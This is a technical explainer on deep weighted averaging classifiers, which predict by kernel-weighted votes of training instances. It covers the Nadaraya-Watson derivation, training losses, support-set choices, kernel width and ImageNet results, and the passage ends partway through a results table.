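# Deep weighted averaging classifiers and explanations by weighted training instances

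## A classifier that predicts by averaging the labels of its training instances

A deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with the labelled examples, or instances, in its training data. Each instance gets more weight the closer it lies to the input in a space that the network has learned. The probability of a class is the total weight of the instances with that label, divided by the total weight of all instances. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) named the method in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* and proposed it as a substitute for the softmax, the usual last layer of a classification network.

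The main advantage of a DWAC is that its predictions can be explained by its training data. An ordinary network compresses its training data into millions of numerical parameters, which don't show which examples led to a given prediction. A DWAC calculates each prediction directly from a weighted list of training instances, so a radiologist could look up the old scans that most influenced the classification of a new one. Card and colleagues recommend the method where people are free to inspect the training data, as in social science research or medical image analysis. They acknowledge that the list does not explain why the network placed those instances close to the new input.

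### What a softmax head computes

A classification network has two parts. The larger part, the feature extractor, turns an input $x$ (such as an image, a sentence, or a row of a table) into a list of numbers $f(x)$. The head turns that list into one probability per class. A linear layer usually connects them, computing the input's embedding $h = W f(x) + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a vector.

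With a softmax head, $h$ has exactly one entry per class, and each entry serves as that class's score. The head raises $e$ to the power of every score and divides by the sum:

$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h_k)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j)}$$

If an image scores 1.2 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the exponentials are 3.32 and 1.22, so the probability of "cat" is 3.32/4.54, or 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same probabilities. The training instances influenced $W$, $b$ and the parameters of $f$ during training, but the head does not use them afterwards, so deleting them would not change any prediction.

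### The weighted average

The alternative comes from statistics. In 1964 Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed a way to estimate the average outcome $y$ at a point $x$ without assuming that the relation between them follows a line or any other fixed shape. The average they wanted is a ratio of two integrals over the joint probability density of $x$ and $y$:

$$E[Y \mid X=x] = \frac{\int y\,P(x,y)\,dy}{\int P(x,y)\,dy}$$

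Nobody knows that density, but one can approximate it by placing a small symmetric bump on each observed pair $(x_i, y_i)$ and adding up the bumps. Integrating over $y$ then reduces each bump in the denominator to its height at $x$, which is the kernel value $K(x,x_i)$. In the numerator each bump contributes the same height times its centre, $y_i$. What remains is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator:

$$\hat m(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(x,x_i)}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}$$

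A kernel is any function that gives a high value to similar pairs and a low value to dissimilar ones, so the estimate is an average of the known outcomes that gives more weight to nearby observations.

To turn this into a classifier, one replaces the numerical outcome $y_i$ with an indicator that equals 1 if instance $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 if it does not. The step is a standard one, and *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) follows it too. Card and colleagues apply the class version to embeddings in place of raw inputs:

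$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} w(h,h_i)}{\sum_j w(h,h_j)}, \qquad w(h,h_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The numerator sums the kernel values of the instances in class $k$, which is called the class support here, and the denominator sums the kernel values of all instances. The kernel is Gaussian. It equals 1 when two embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant $\sigma$. Most textbooks write $2\sigma^2$ where this kernel has $2\sigma$, so $\sigma$ here corresponds to the variance. Card, Zhang and Smith fix $\sigma$ at 1/2, though other values are possible, and let the network adjust the spread of its embeddings. The kernel value is then $\exp(-\text{squared distance})$.

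Suppose a training set holds just five instances, at these squared distances from a new input:

| Instance | Class | Squared distance | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 2 | A | 0.3 | 0.741 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 4 | B | 1.0 | 0.368 |
| 5 | B | 1.2 | 0.301 |

Class A has a support of 1.646 and class B a support of 1.276. Dividing each by their total, 2.92, gives probabilities of 0.563 for A and 0.437 for B. The classifier predicts A because A's two instances lie nearest to the input, though a plain count of labels would have favored B three to two.

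A DWAC's prediction can also be written as a softmax over the logarithms of the class supports. Here those logarithms are 0.498 for A and 0.243 for B, and applying softmax to them gives the same probability for A, 0.563. A DWAC differs from a softmax head in computing these scores from specific training instances, which can be listed, rather than from learned parameters.

The head therefore has no parameters of its own, and the instances whose labels it averages determine which classes it can predict. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, call these instances the support set, which may be all or part of the training data. They point out that a user who already knows an input belongs to one of a few classes can restrict the support set to those classes. Any class with no instances in the set gets a probability of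 exactly zero.

### Why the embedding matters

The 1964 formula doesn't require a neural network, and one could compute the kernel on raw inputs. This works badly on the data that interests machine learning researchers. An image in Fashion MNIST, a standard collection of small clothing pictures, has 784 pixels, and the film reviews that Card, Zhang and Smith used have a vocabulary of 112,000 words, each of them a dimension. In spaces of that size, even a large training set is sparse, and distance becomes a poor way to tell similar points from dissimilar ones. Under broad conditions, the ratio between a point's distances to its farthest and nearest neighbours approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, an effect that can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* explains that the gap between the two distances need not vanish,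 but it grows more slowly than the nearest distance does.

This is a serious problem for a weighted average. If the five instances above lie at distances between 1.00 and 1.01, their kernel values all fall between 0.361 and 0.368. Every vote then counts about the same, and A gets roughly 0.4, its share of the training set, whatever the input is. A narrower kernel just gives the whole vote to the nearest instance, and the small difference in distance that makes it nearest may well be noise.

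Raw distance also counts irrelevant features as much as relevant ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports a small test of this, which added 18 noise features to three synthetic problems with two informative features each. Kernels on the raw inputs degraded substantially, while the same kernels on the embeddings of a network pretrained on synthetic tables kept clean boundaries between the classes. On a real dataset of diabetes diagnoses, a vote among the five nearest neighbours classified 75.3% of 154 test patients correctly in the learned space and 68.8% in the raw one, a difference of only ten patients. But neighbours in the learned space resembled the patient much more closely in glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature, and less closely in insulin and skin thickness.

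A learned embedding can fix both problems, because it can have few dimensions and training can place instances with the same label close together. The second property may matter more. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, got good results on tables with a learned projection that did not reduce the number of dimensions.

### Where the idea came from

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea of classifying a thing by its resemblance to known things back to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, from the early 11th century. Learning the distance used to measure that resemblance is much more recent. In *Neighbourhood Components Analysis* (2004), Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues trained a linear map of the inputs. Each training point picked another as its neighbour, with a probability proportional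 to $\exp(-\text{squared distance})$ after the map. They adjusted the map to maximise the expected number of points that would pick a neighbour of their own class. They noted that a neural network could replace the linear map, and Salakhutdinov and Hinton built one in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure* (2007). Their network reduced images of handwritten digits to 30 numbers and misclassified 1.08% of the test images, against 1.4% for support vector machines, a strong rival method at the time. Both teams used soft, weighted neighbours only in training and classified test points by a plain vote among the nearest few.

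Work on one-shot learning, the task of recognising a class from a single labelled example, made the weighted vote the prediction itself. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) predicted a label as a weighted sum of the labels in a small support set, typically five to 25 examples, and tested on classes absent from training. It described the weights as attention, the operation central to transformers. Miftachov and colleagues note that standard attention is a Nadaraya-Watson average with an exponential kernel. Attention usually passes the new item and the stored items through different maps, whereas a DWAC embeds both with the same network, so its weights depend on distance within one space. Card, Zhang and Smith applied the weighted vote to ordinary classification, with fixed classes and up to several hundred thousand voting training instances. They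 showed that it fits on top of almost any network and argued for it as a source of explanations. Wang and Sabuncu later called the same construction a Nadaraya-Watson head, and Ye and colleagues named their version for tabular data ModernNCA.

### Two methods that resemble it

Prototype networks also explain a prediction by resemblance. ProtoPNet, an example in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), matches regions of an image with prototypical parts that it learned in training. Such a network keeps a limited number of prototypes, so its explanations are short, but the prototypes are learned parameters, whereas a DWAC compares the input with the training instances themselves. A softmax head is loosely a prototype classifier too. Wu, Efros and Yu (2018) observe in *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis* that it holds one learned vector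 per class and that training aligns all instances of the class with that vector. Voting among neighbours does not require this alignment. If the class "shoe" contains boots and sandals, the two can form separate clusters, and a new sandal only needs to be near the other sandals.

The two approaches overlap. To save computation, Wang and Sabuncu also tried a support set made of a few cluster centres per class. Those centres are averages and correspond to no real instance, so this version is effectively a prototype classifier. Their other variant keeps the real instance nearest to each centre, so its support set still consists of training instances.

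Looking up neighbours after a prediction is a more common practice, and easier to mistake for predicting from training instances. An engineer trains an ordinary softmax network, finds the training instances whose internal representations are closest to that of a new input, and presents them as the reason for the prediction, although the network did not use them to compute it. Card, Zhang and Smith call such a lookup an approximation, and it can mislead. Suppose $f(x)$ has two coordinates, and the softmax head scores class A by the first coordinate and class B by its negative, ignoring the second coordinate. A new input at (0.2, 0) gets A with probability 0.60. Its nearest training instance is at (−0.2, 0), on the other side of the decision boundary, and has label B, so the lookup would present a B instance as the reason for predicting A. Another instance, at (0.2, 5), gets exactly the same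 scores as the input but is more than ten times as far away, so the lookup may omit it.

There is a gap in real networks as well. Wu and colleagues took three image classifiers trained with a softmax on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and replaced the head with a vote among neighbours in the last layer's features. With a single neighbour, accuracy fell by between 4.7 and 6.7 percentage points, so the lookup must have given a different label from the network on at least that share of the images. With 30 neighbours the drop shrank to about one point, though two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. *GraphNNK* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that classify graphs, where a neighbour-based classifier using the final embeddings at the end of training generally did worse than the original head.

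Letting the neighbours make the prediction closes part of the gap. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel did this in 2018 with deep k-nearest neighbours, which trains a conventional network and then classifies by a vote among neighbours across all of its layers. The neighbours then account for the prediction, but training does not optimize the embedding for that vote. Card, Zhang and Smith train the network on the weighted vote from the start, using the other instances in each small training batch in place of the full training set.

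## Building and training the classifier

Turning an existing classification network into a DWAC takes only a few changes. The builder keeps the feature extractor $f(x)$ and the linear layer after it but removes the softmax. The builder can then choose how many numbers the linear layer outputs, because a DWAC uses them only to measure distances. In the Fashion MNIST network of Card and colleagues, $f(x)$ has 128 numbers. The matrix $W$ reduces them to ten for a softmax over the ten classes, but a DWAC also works with two, three or five. One could also drop $W$ and $b$ and measure distances on $f(x)$ directly, but Card and colleagues kept them so that the two kinds of network would differ as little as possible.

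Card, Zhang and Smith made the same change to small fully connected networks for tables, convolutional networks for images, and a convolutional network with attention for text. They published code that trains the original and modified versions of each. In every case they held back 10% of the training data to decide when to stop training, and the classifier doesn't use those instances to make predictions.

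### The loss on a training batch

Training adjusts the parameters so that the vote gives each training instance a high probability of its own label. Ideally, all the other training instances would take part in that vote. But every update changes the network and therefore every embedding, so a full vote would mean running the whole training set through the network at each step. Card and colleagues let only the current batch vote. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, they shuffle the instances into batches $\mathcal{B}$ of size $B$ and minimise the log loss on each batch:

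$$L(\mathcal{B}) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}} \log \hat P(y=y_j \mid x_j), \qquad \hat P(y=k \mid x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}\setminus\{j\},\;y_i=k} w(h_j,h_i)}{\sum_{l\in\mathcal{B}\setminus\{j\}} w(h_j,h_l)}$$

Each instance in the batch is classified by the weighted votes of all the others. The set $\mathcal{B}\setminus\{j\}$ excludes instance $j$ from voting on itself. Without this exclusion training would fail, because an instance lies at distance zero from itself and its own vote would have the highest possible kernel value, 1. The network could then bring the loss close to zero by moving all embeddings far apart, without learning which instances are alike.

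Suppose the input in the earlier five-instance example is a training instance of class A, and those five instances are the rest of its batch. The vote gives A a probability of 0.563, so this instance contributes $-\log 0.563 = 0.574$ to the loss. If the probability were 0.9, it would contribute 0.105.

The log loss uses the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas the original neighbourhood components analysis maximised the sum of the probabilities themselves. The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, so the older objective gives a badly placed instance with a probability of 0.01 a gradient only a hundredth as large as the log loss does. Ye and colleagues found that the log loss worked slightly better on tabular data.

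### Why a few close neighbours are enough

The gradient shows how training moves an embedding. Wu and colleagues derived it for embeddings of length 1, with the dot product as the measure of similarity. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is two minus twice the dot product, so their weight shares equal those of the Gaussian kernel with the same $\sigma$. Let $p_{ik}$ be the weight share of instance $k$ in the vote on instance $i$, let $\Omega_i$ be the other instances of $i$'s class, and let $p_i$ be the sum of their shares, which is the probability of the correct label. The gradient of the loss $J_i = -\log p_i$ is then

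$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\sum_k p_{ik}\,h_k - \sum_{k\in\Omega_i}\tilde p_{ik}\,h_k\right), \qquad \tilde p_{ik} = \frac{p_{ik}}{p_i}$$

The same formula holds for the DWAC's Gaussian kernel without the restriction to length 1. Its first sum is the weighted average position of all voters. The second is the weighted average position of the voters in $i$'s own class, with their shares rescaled to add up to 1. Splitting the first sum by class gives a form that is easier to read:

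$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1-p_i}{\sigma}\,\left(m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{own}}\right)$$

Here $m_{\text{own}}$ and $m_{\text{other}}$ are the weighted average positions of the voters inside and outside $i$'s class. Training moves an embedding against its gradient, so $h_i$ moves towards nearby members of its own class and away from nearby members of other classes. The factor $1-p_i$ shrinks the step as the vote improves. In a DWAC the voters move too, those in $i$'s class towards $h_i$ and the others away from it.

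A distant instance of the same class has almost no effect on $m_{\text{own}}$. Suppose again that the class "shoe" has sandals and boots in separate clusters. One sandal has three other sandals at squared distance 0.2, three boots at squared distance 9 and three shirts at squared distance 4. With $\sigma = 1/2$, each of the other sandals has a kernel value of 0.819, each shirt 0.018 and each boot 0.0001. The probability of "shoe" is 0.978, and the boots contribute about 0.015% of the total kernel value from the sandal's own class. Moving the boots closer would hardly lower the loss, so the two clusters can stay apart.

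Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, tested this on artificial data. They drew the points of each class from two separate clusters in the plane and moved the points directly by gradient descent on the same loss. Every class still had two separate clusters afterwards. The loss therefore permits separate clusters, but the test involved no network, and a network with millions of parameters may still bring the clusters together.

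### When a class has no votes

The batch loss has a serious weakness. If no other instance of $j$'s class is in the batch, the numerator is an empty sum, the estimated probability is exactly zero and the loss is infinite. With $C$ classes of equal size, each of the other $B-1$ instances misses the class with probability $1-1/C$, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{B-1}$$

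If classes are equally common, the chance that a random batch of 32 contains no instances of a given class is less than one in a billion with two classes and about 20% with 20 classes. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 256, it is 77%. Card and colleagues worked with between two and 20 classes, so the problem was relatively mild for them. A rare class can be missing from a batch regardless of the number of classes. For example, a class with 1% of the instances has a 28% chance of being absent from a batch of 128.

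A programmer can avoid the infinite loss by skipping these instances or by adding a small constant to the probability, but the model still learns nothing from classifying them in that step. An empty sum does not depend on the embeddings, so its gradient is zero. Adding the constant to the class support instead gives a gradient that only pushes each instance away from every voter.

Small batches also make it harder for a class to keep separate clusters. Suppose the sandal's batch contains the three shirts and one other shoe, a boot at squared distance 9. The boot's rescaled share $\tilde p_{ik}$ is 1 because it is the only other shoe. The probability of "shoe" falls to 0.002, the factor $1-p_i$ is almost 1, and the sandal moves towards the boot at nearly full strength. With 20 classes and a batch of 32, an instance has on average only 1.6 others of its class in the batch, so this must happen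 often. The gradient leaves clusters separate only if an instance's batch usually contains another member of its cluster.

The simplest fix is to include several examples of each chosen class in a batch. *Support Neighbor Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2018), on recognising the same person in different photographs, builds each batch from $Q$ images of each of $P$ randomly chosen people, so every image has $Q-1$ others of its class. But a batch of 256 with four images per class covers only 64 classes, so with 1,000 classes, each image is compared with few of the classes it might be confused with.

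### Finding more voters

Three groups have drawn voters from outside the batch. They differ mainly in how many voters they use and whether the voters' embeddings are up to date.

| Method | Voters on each training input | Their embeddings | Can the input's class be empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | The rest of the batch | Current | Yes, often with many classes |
| Wu and colleagues | The whole training set | Stored, up to an epoch old or more | Only if the class has a single instance |
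| Wang and Sabuncu | 10 random instances, or 250 on their largest dataset | Current | No, by rule |
| Ye and colleagues | A random 5–60% of the training set | Current | Only for very small classes |

Wu and colleagues store an embedding and a label for every training image. At each step they run a batch through the network and compare each new embedding with all the stored ones except the image's own. They calculate the gradient above while holding the stored embeddings fixed. They then update the network and replace each batch image's stored entry with a weighted average of the old entry and the new embedding. The old entry's weight is 50% at the start of training and 90% at the end.

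Each entry is refreshed once per epoch. With a million images and batches of 256, about 3,900 updates pass between refreshes, and the averaging makes the entries even more out of date. In *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an image network from scratch on product photographs and measured how far the embedding of the same image moved over 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. Over the longer intervals, the embeddings moved a lot early in training, became fairly stable within about 3,000 updates, and moved even less after the learning rate dropped. They also proved, for a single pair of images, that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the error in the stored embedding.

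That is reassuring for intervals of up to 1,000 updates, but entries in Wu and colleagues' memory go about four times as long between refreshes. *Adaptive Cross Batch Normalization for Metric Learning* (2023) argues that slow drift still adds up when the batch is small compared with the memory, and that the early phase, when drift is fastest, matters most. Wu and colleagues report that the approximation worked well in practice, though their network converged a little more slowly than the softmax version, which they attribute partly to the stale entries.

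Wang and colleagues use a more up-to-date memory. They train normally for 1,000 updates, then keep a queue of recent embeddings, adding the current batch and dropping the oldest at each step. They designed the queue for losses that compare pairs of images, but it could also supply the examples for a weighted vote. With 1,000 classes, a queue of 20 batches of 256 would cut the chance that a given class has no examples from 77% for a single batch to about 0.6%, and no embedding would be more than 20 updates old. Each input would still be compared with only about five examples of its own class, against roughly a thousand in the full memory.

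**Random support sets.** For each input, Wang and Sabuncu draw a new support set from the training data that includes the input's class. They run the support images through the current network, so the embeddings are up to date and training adjusts them too. For most of their datasets, they use ten support images per input. On Bird-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, each training step handles four inputs with ten support images each.

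They also tried other ways of dividing 40 voters among the inputs of a training step. The error rate was lowest, near 47%, with four inputs and ten voters each or five inputs and eight voters each. It rose to 54.7% with one input and 40 voters, and to 58.2% with 20 inputs and two voters each. They reason that very few inputs make the updates noisy, while very few voters leave each input too little to compare against.

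This scheme computes few distances for the number of images it processes. Four inputs with ten voters each give 40 distances from 44 images, whereas a leave-one-out batch of 44 images gives 946. On iNaturalist, with 10,000 species, Wang and Sabuncu therefore let 128 inputs share one support set of 250 images, which gives 32,000 distances from 378 images. Laenen and Bertinetto criticise any division of a batch into inputs and voters for this reason in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (2020). Dividing a typical batch of 400 images into 100 voters and 300 inputs uses only 30,000 of the 79,800 possible distances. In their experiments, the undivided leave-one-out loss did better at every batch size they tried.

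This result comes from classes absent from training, so it may not carry over fully to a classifier with fixed classes. It does suggest that the same computation would be better used on a batch composed by class, in which every image is both an input and a voter. A batch of eleven species with four images each would give all 946 distances between images, and every image would have three voters of the right species.

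The condition on the support set also makes the vote easier during training than at test time, when the vote is over the full training set. In a support set of ten instances, the correct species always makes up at least a tenth of the set, compared with about one two-hundredth of the full training set.

For each batch, Ye and colleagues draw a random fraction of the training set as candidate neighbours, which vote on every input in the batch. They tune this fraction between 5% and 60%. At test time, the whole training set votes.

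Across 45 tables, sampling 30–50% of the training set gave better results than using all of it. Ye and colleagues think this is because sampling makes the task harder and more varied, which makes the embedding more robust to noisy neighbours. This seems to conflict with Laenen and Bertinetto's finding that discarding distances hurts performance, but the amounts differ. Sampling 30% of a 10,000-row table still leaves 3,000 rows to vote, while Laenen and Bertinetto started from batches of at most 512 images.

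Sampling 30% of the training set at each step suits tabular data because the networks are small. With a million photographs, it would mean running 300,000 images through a large network at every step. The sample can also miss a rare class. If a class has five instances and one of them is being classified, a 30% sample includes none of the other four with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%.

The plain batch loss is enough for a problem with a few balanced classes. For many classes and a large network, a queue or a full memory is the practical choice. For tabular data, one can sample training instances.

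### Time and memory

Comparing all pairs in a batch of $B$ examples takes $O(B^2h)$ operations, where $h$ is the length of the embedding. The last layer of a softmax network takes $O(Bhc)$ for $c$ classes. With a batch of 128, ten classes and an embedding of ten numbers, these come to roughly 164,000 and 13,000 operations. Both are small compared with the feature extractor's count, which in an image network is millions of operations per image.

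In Card and colleagues' experiments, a DWAC took about 50% longer per epoch than the softmax version. Almost all of the extra time goes into checking progress on the held-back data after each epoch, because that check uses the full vote and so needs new embeddings for the entire training set. This adds a forward pass through the network but no backward pass to compute gradients, so Card and colleagues expect the total time to be at most about double. Checking every second epoch should roughly halve the extra time.

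Wu and colleagues' memory of stored embeddings adds about 30% to the network's running time. For a million images, with embeddings of 128 numbers and batches of 256, it needs 6.5 GB on the graphics processor (GPU), of which the embeddings take 0.5 GB. The rest holds the similarities between the batch and every stored image, and the values derived from them. The total grows in proportion to the training set, and they say their implementation could not handle ten times as much data.

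After training, the network computes the final embedding of every training instance in one last pass. The classifier stores these embeddings with their labels and no longer needs the original inputs, except to show them in explanations. For Fashion MNIST, 54,000 embeddings of ten numbers each take up only about 2 MB. The entries of a training memory cannot replace these embeddings, because earlier versions of the network produced them.

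A new input then needs one pass through the network and one comparison with each stored embedding. On Bird-200, with 5,794 training images, Wang and Sabuncu measured 4.00 milliseconds for a softmax head and 7.76 for the full support set. Wu and colleagues, however, describe an exhaustive search through a million entries as negligible compared with running the network. Comparing an input with 5,794 embeddings of 128 numbers takes under a million multiplications, which a GPU finishes in far less than a millisecond. Most of the extra 3.76 milliseconds therefore probably comes from the implementation, and there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the dataset.

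When the search becomes slow, an index can speed it up. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* uses a k-d tree, which divides the space into nested regions so that a search can skip most of them. Building the tree takes $O(n\log n)$ operations for $n$ instances, and finding the $k$ nearest takes $O(k+\log n)$ instead of $O(n)$. Only those $k$ instances vote, so the result approximates the full vote. The tree loses most of its advantage when embeddings have many dimensions, which is a further reason to keep them low-dimensional.

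### Voting with fewer instances

The other way to save time at prediction is to shrink the support set. Wang and Sabuncu compare the full training set with three smaller sets, each with $k$ voters per class:

- Random: $k$ training instances of each class, drawn by chance.
- Cluster: the centres that k-means clustering finds when it divides the embeddings of a class into $k$ groups. Each centre is the average of its group.
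- Closest cluster: the real training instance nearest to each of those centres.

On Bird-200, prediction takes 4.05 milliseconds with one voter per class and 4.78 with ten, both close to the time for a softmax head. Cluster centres usually predict better than random instances and nearly as well as the full training set. The real instances nearest the centres are often only slightly worse.

All three give every class the same number of voters, whereas in the full set a class with nine times as many instances has nine times as many potential votes. If the training data reflect how common each class is, the smaller set discards that information unless $k$ varies by class. Information about frequency is also lost within a class, because a group of 90 images and a group of ten each get one voter.

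Using cluster centres removes much of a DWAC's ability to explain its predictions. The centres correspond to no real instances, so the only explanation available is that the input lies near the average of some group.

A centre can even lie where there are no instances. Suppose each class gets one centre, and half the shoes are sandals and half are boots, in two tight clusters at distance 4. The shoe centre lies halfway between them, at distance 2 from both. A new sandal in the middle of its cluster has a kernel value of 0.018 with that centre. If the shirts sit tightly around a centre at squared distance 3 from the sandal, their kernel value is 0.050, and the classifier predicts "shirt" with probability 0.73. The full support set, with as many shirts as shoes, would give "shoe" a probability of about 0.91. Two centres per class would solve this case, but nobody knows in advance how many clusters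 a class has.

Replacing each cluster centre with the nearest real instance lets readers look at actual examples again. Wang and Sabuncu found that with one image per bird species, the chosen image was a typical example, and with nine, the images showed a variety of poses and backgrounds. Each chosen instance's share of the weight is its actual contribution to the prediction. But the instance also represents a group, and the list no longer shows whether another training image, perhaps a mislabelled one, is closer to the input.

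Wang and Sabuncu suggest using cluster centres for routine predictions and the full training set for the few doubtful ones that someone wants to examine. This saves computation, but the two support sets produce two different classifiers. If the full set is to explain a prediction, it should also make that prediction. Otherwise, the user is only looking up neighbours after the fact. The two classifiers would disagree on the sandal, for example, where the listed training instances would support "shoe" although the system had answered "shirt".

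## Setting the kernel width

The support set determines which instances contribute to a prediction, and the kernel width σ determines how fast an instance's weight falls with distance. A small σ lets the few nearest instances decide the prediction, while a large one gives distant instances almost as much weight as near ones. People who apply the Nadaraya-Watson estimator to raw data have to choose a width. *Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts with Nadaraya-Watson Kernel* (2025) notes that this width is typically unknown, so they treat it as a hyperparameter and find it by trial. Card and colleagues could skip this step and keep σ at 1/2 for all nine of their datasets.

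### How the network learns its own width

Fixing σ costs nothing because stretching the embeddings has the same effect as narrowing the kernel. Multiplying every embedding by a constant $c$ gives

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c\,h-c\,h_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}{2\,(\sigma/c^2)}\right)$$

so the classifier behaves as if σ had become $\sigma/c^2$. The last linear layer can do this stretching. Since $h-h_i = W(f(x)-f(x_i))$, the vector $b$ cancels out and the matrix $W$ alone sets the scale. To get the effect of σ = 0.05 while σ stays at 1/2, training only has to make $W$ about 3.2 times larger, because 3.2² is about 10.

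The value σ = 1/2 alone therefore doesn't show how local the vote is. In Card, Zhang and Smith's two-dimensional embeddings of Fashion MNIST, the points spread over roughly 25 units in each direction. At σ = 1/2 the kernel value falls to 0.018 at a distance of 2, so each vote reaches only a small part of the embedding space.

One can also see which way training pushes the width. *Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts with Nadaraya-Watson Kernel* writes the kernel as $\exp(-w\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2)$ with a learnable $w$, which corresponds to $1/\sigma$ here. Differentiating the log loss on one instance by $w$ gives

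$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{all}}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{own}}$ is the weighted average squared distance to the voters of the instance's own class and $D_{\text{all}}$ the same average over all voters. In the five-instance example, with A as the correct label, these are 0.19 and 0.46, so gradient descent raises $w$ and narrows the kernel. With B as the correct label, $D_{\text{own}}$ is 0.81 and the kernel widens.

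If every training instance's nearest voter has the right label, narrowing the kernel can bring the log loss arbitrarily close to zero. Only early stopping or a penalty on large parameters then keeps the width from shrinking further. This also applies to a DWAC with a fixed σ, since a larger $W$ has the same effect as a larger $w$.

### Embeddings of length 1

Wu and colleagues scale each embedding to length 1. This cancels any rescaling of $W$, so the kernel width σ has to be chosen separately.

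A kernel width of σ = 1/2 would fail badly with 1,000 classes. Two points on the sphere have a squared distance of at most 4, so at this width no kernel value can fall below $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. Suppose an image coincides with all instances of its own class and all other instances lie at the opposite point of the sphere. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the correct class still gets a probability of only $1/(1+999\times 0.018)$, about 5%, compared with 98% for two classes. The kernel therefore has to be narrower when there are more classes. At σ = 0.05 the problem disappears even if the other classes lie only at right angles to the image.

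### The five instances at other widths

A single number can describe how widely the vote is spread. Let $s_i$ be the weight share of instance $i$. The effective number of instances is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If ten instances have a tenth of the weight each, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 10. If one instance has all the weight, it is 1. For the five instances from the first section, it changes with σ as follows:

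| σ | Share of the nearest instance | Probability of A | Predicted class | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.98 | A | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.56 | A | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.44 | B | 4.95 |
| Towards infinity | 0.20 | 0.40 | B | 5 |

The first and last rows show the limits of any weighted vote. As σ approaches 0, the kernel value of the second-nearest instance becomes negligible relative to that of the nearest, so the classifier copies the nearest instance's label. As σ grows, all kernel values approach 1, so every input gets the class frequencies of the support set as its predicted probabilities, here two fifths for A. In contrast, dividing the scores of a softmax head by an ever larger number makes all classes approach equal probability, however common they are.

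Wu and colleagues instead measured spread by counting how many of the nearest neighbours it takes to reach 50%, 70% or 90% of the total weight. Most ImageNet validation images needed around 100 to 500. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) uses the entropy of softmax weights, though its weights belong to the neurons of a layer. Raising $e$ to the entropy also gives a number of instances. Small shares count for more in this number, so it is 4.6 instead of 4.4 at σ = 1/2 and 1.6 instead of 1.3 at σ = 0.05.

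The kernel value falls with distance at every σ, so changing the width never changes the order of the most influential instances. But it can change the predicted label. In the example, the label switches from A to B at σ ≈ 0.83 because A has closer instances but B has more of them, and the width determines which counts for more.

Dividing all of a softmax head's scores by the same positive number cannot change its predicted class, because the highest score stays the highest. Changing the kernel width of a DWAC is sure to leave the predicted class unchanged only if each class has a single voter. When Wang and Sabuncu tuned the width of trained classifiers with one cluster centre per class, the error rates on all four datasets stayed the same to two decimal places.

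With many voters per class, the label can depend on the width quite often. Card, Zhang and Smith measured how often the single nearest training instance has the label that the full vote predicts, which is the share of predicted labels that would stay the same if σ shrank to zero after training. The share was 95% on Fashion MNIST, 96% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 78% on Amazon product reviews, and 76% on Covertype (a table for predicting types of forest cover).

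Raising each class support to the same power before normalising sharpens or softens the probabilities without changing any predicted label. Squaring the supports 1.646 and 1.276, for example, moves the probability of A from 0.56 to 0.62. However, an instance's weight then depends on the total support of its class as well as on its distance, so the probability no longer equals the sum of the weight shares.

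### Trials on ImageNet

Wu, Efros and Yu trained the same image network (ResNet-18, with embeddings of 128 numbers and length 1) at four widths and classified the ImageNet validation images by a weighted vote of the nearest neighbours:

| σ | Accuracy with 1 neighbour | Accuracy with 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.87% | 67.93% |
| 0.05 | 67.39% | 70.59% |
| 0.03 | 66.98% | 70.33% |
| 0.02 | Training did not converge | Training did not converge |

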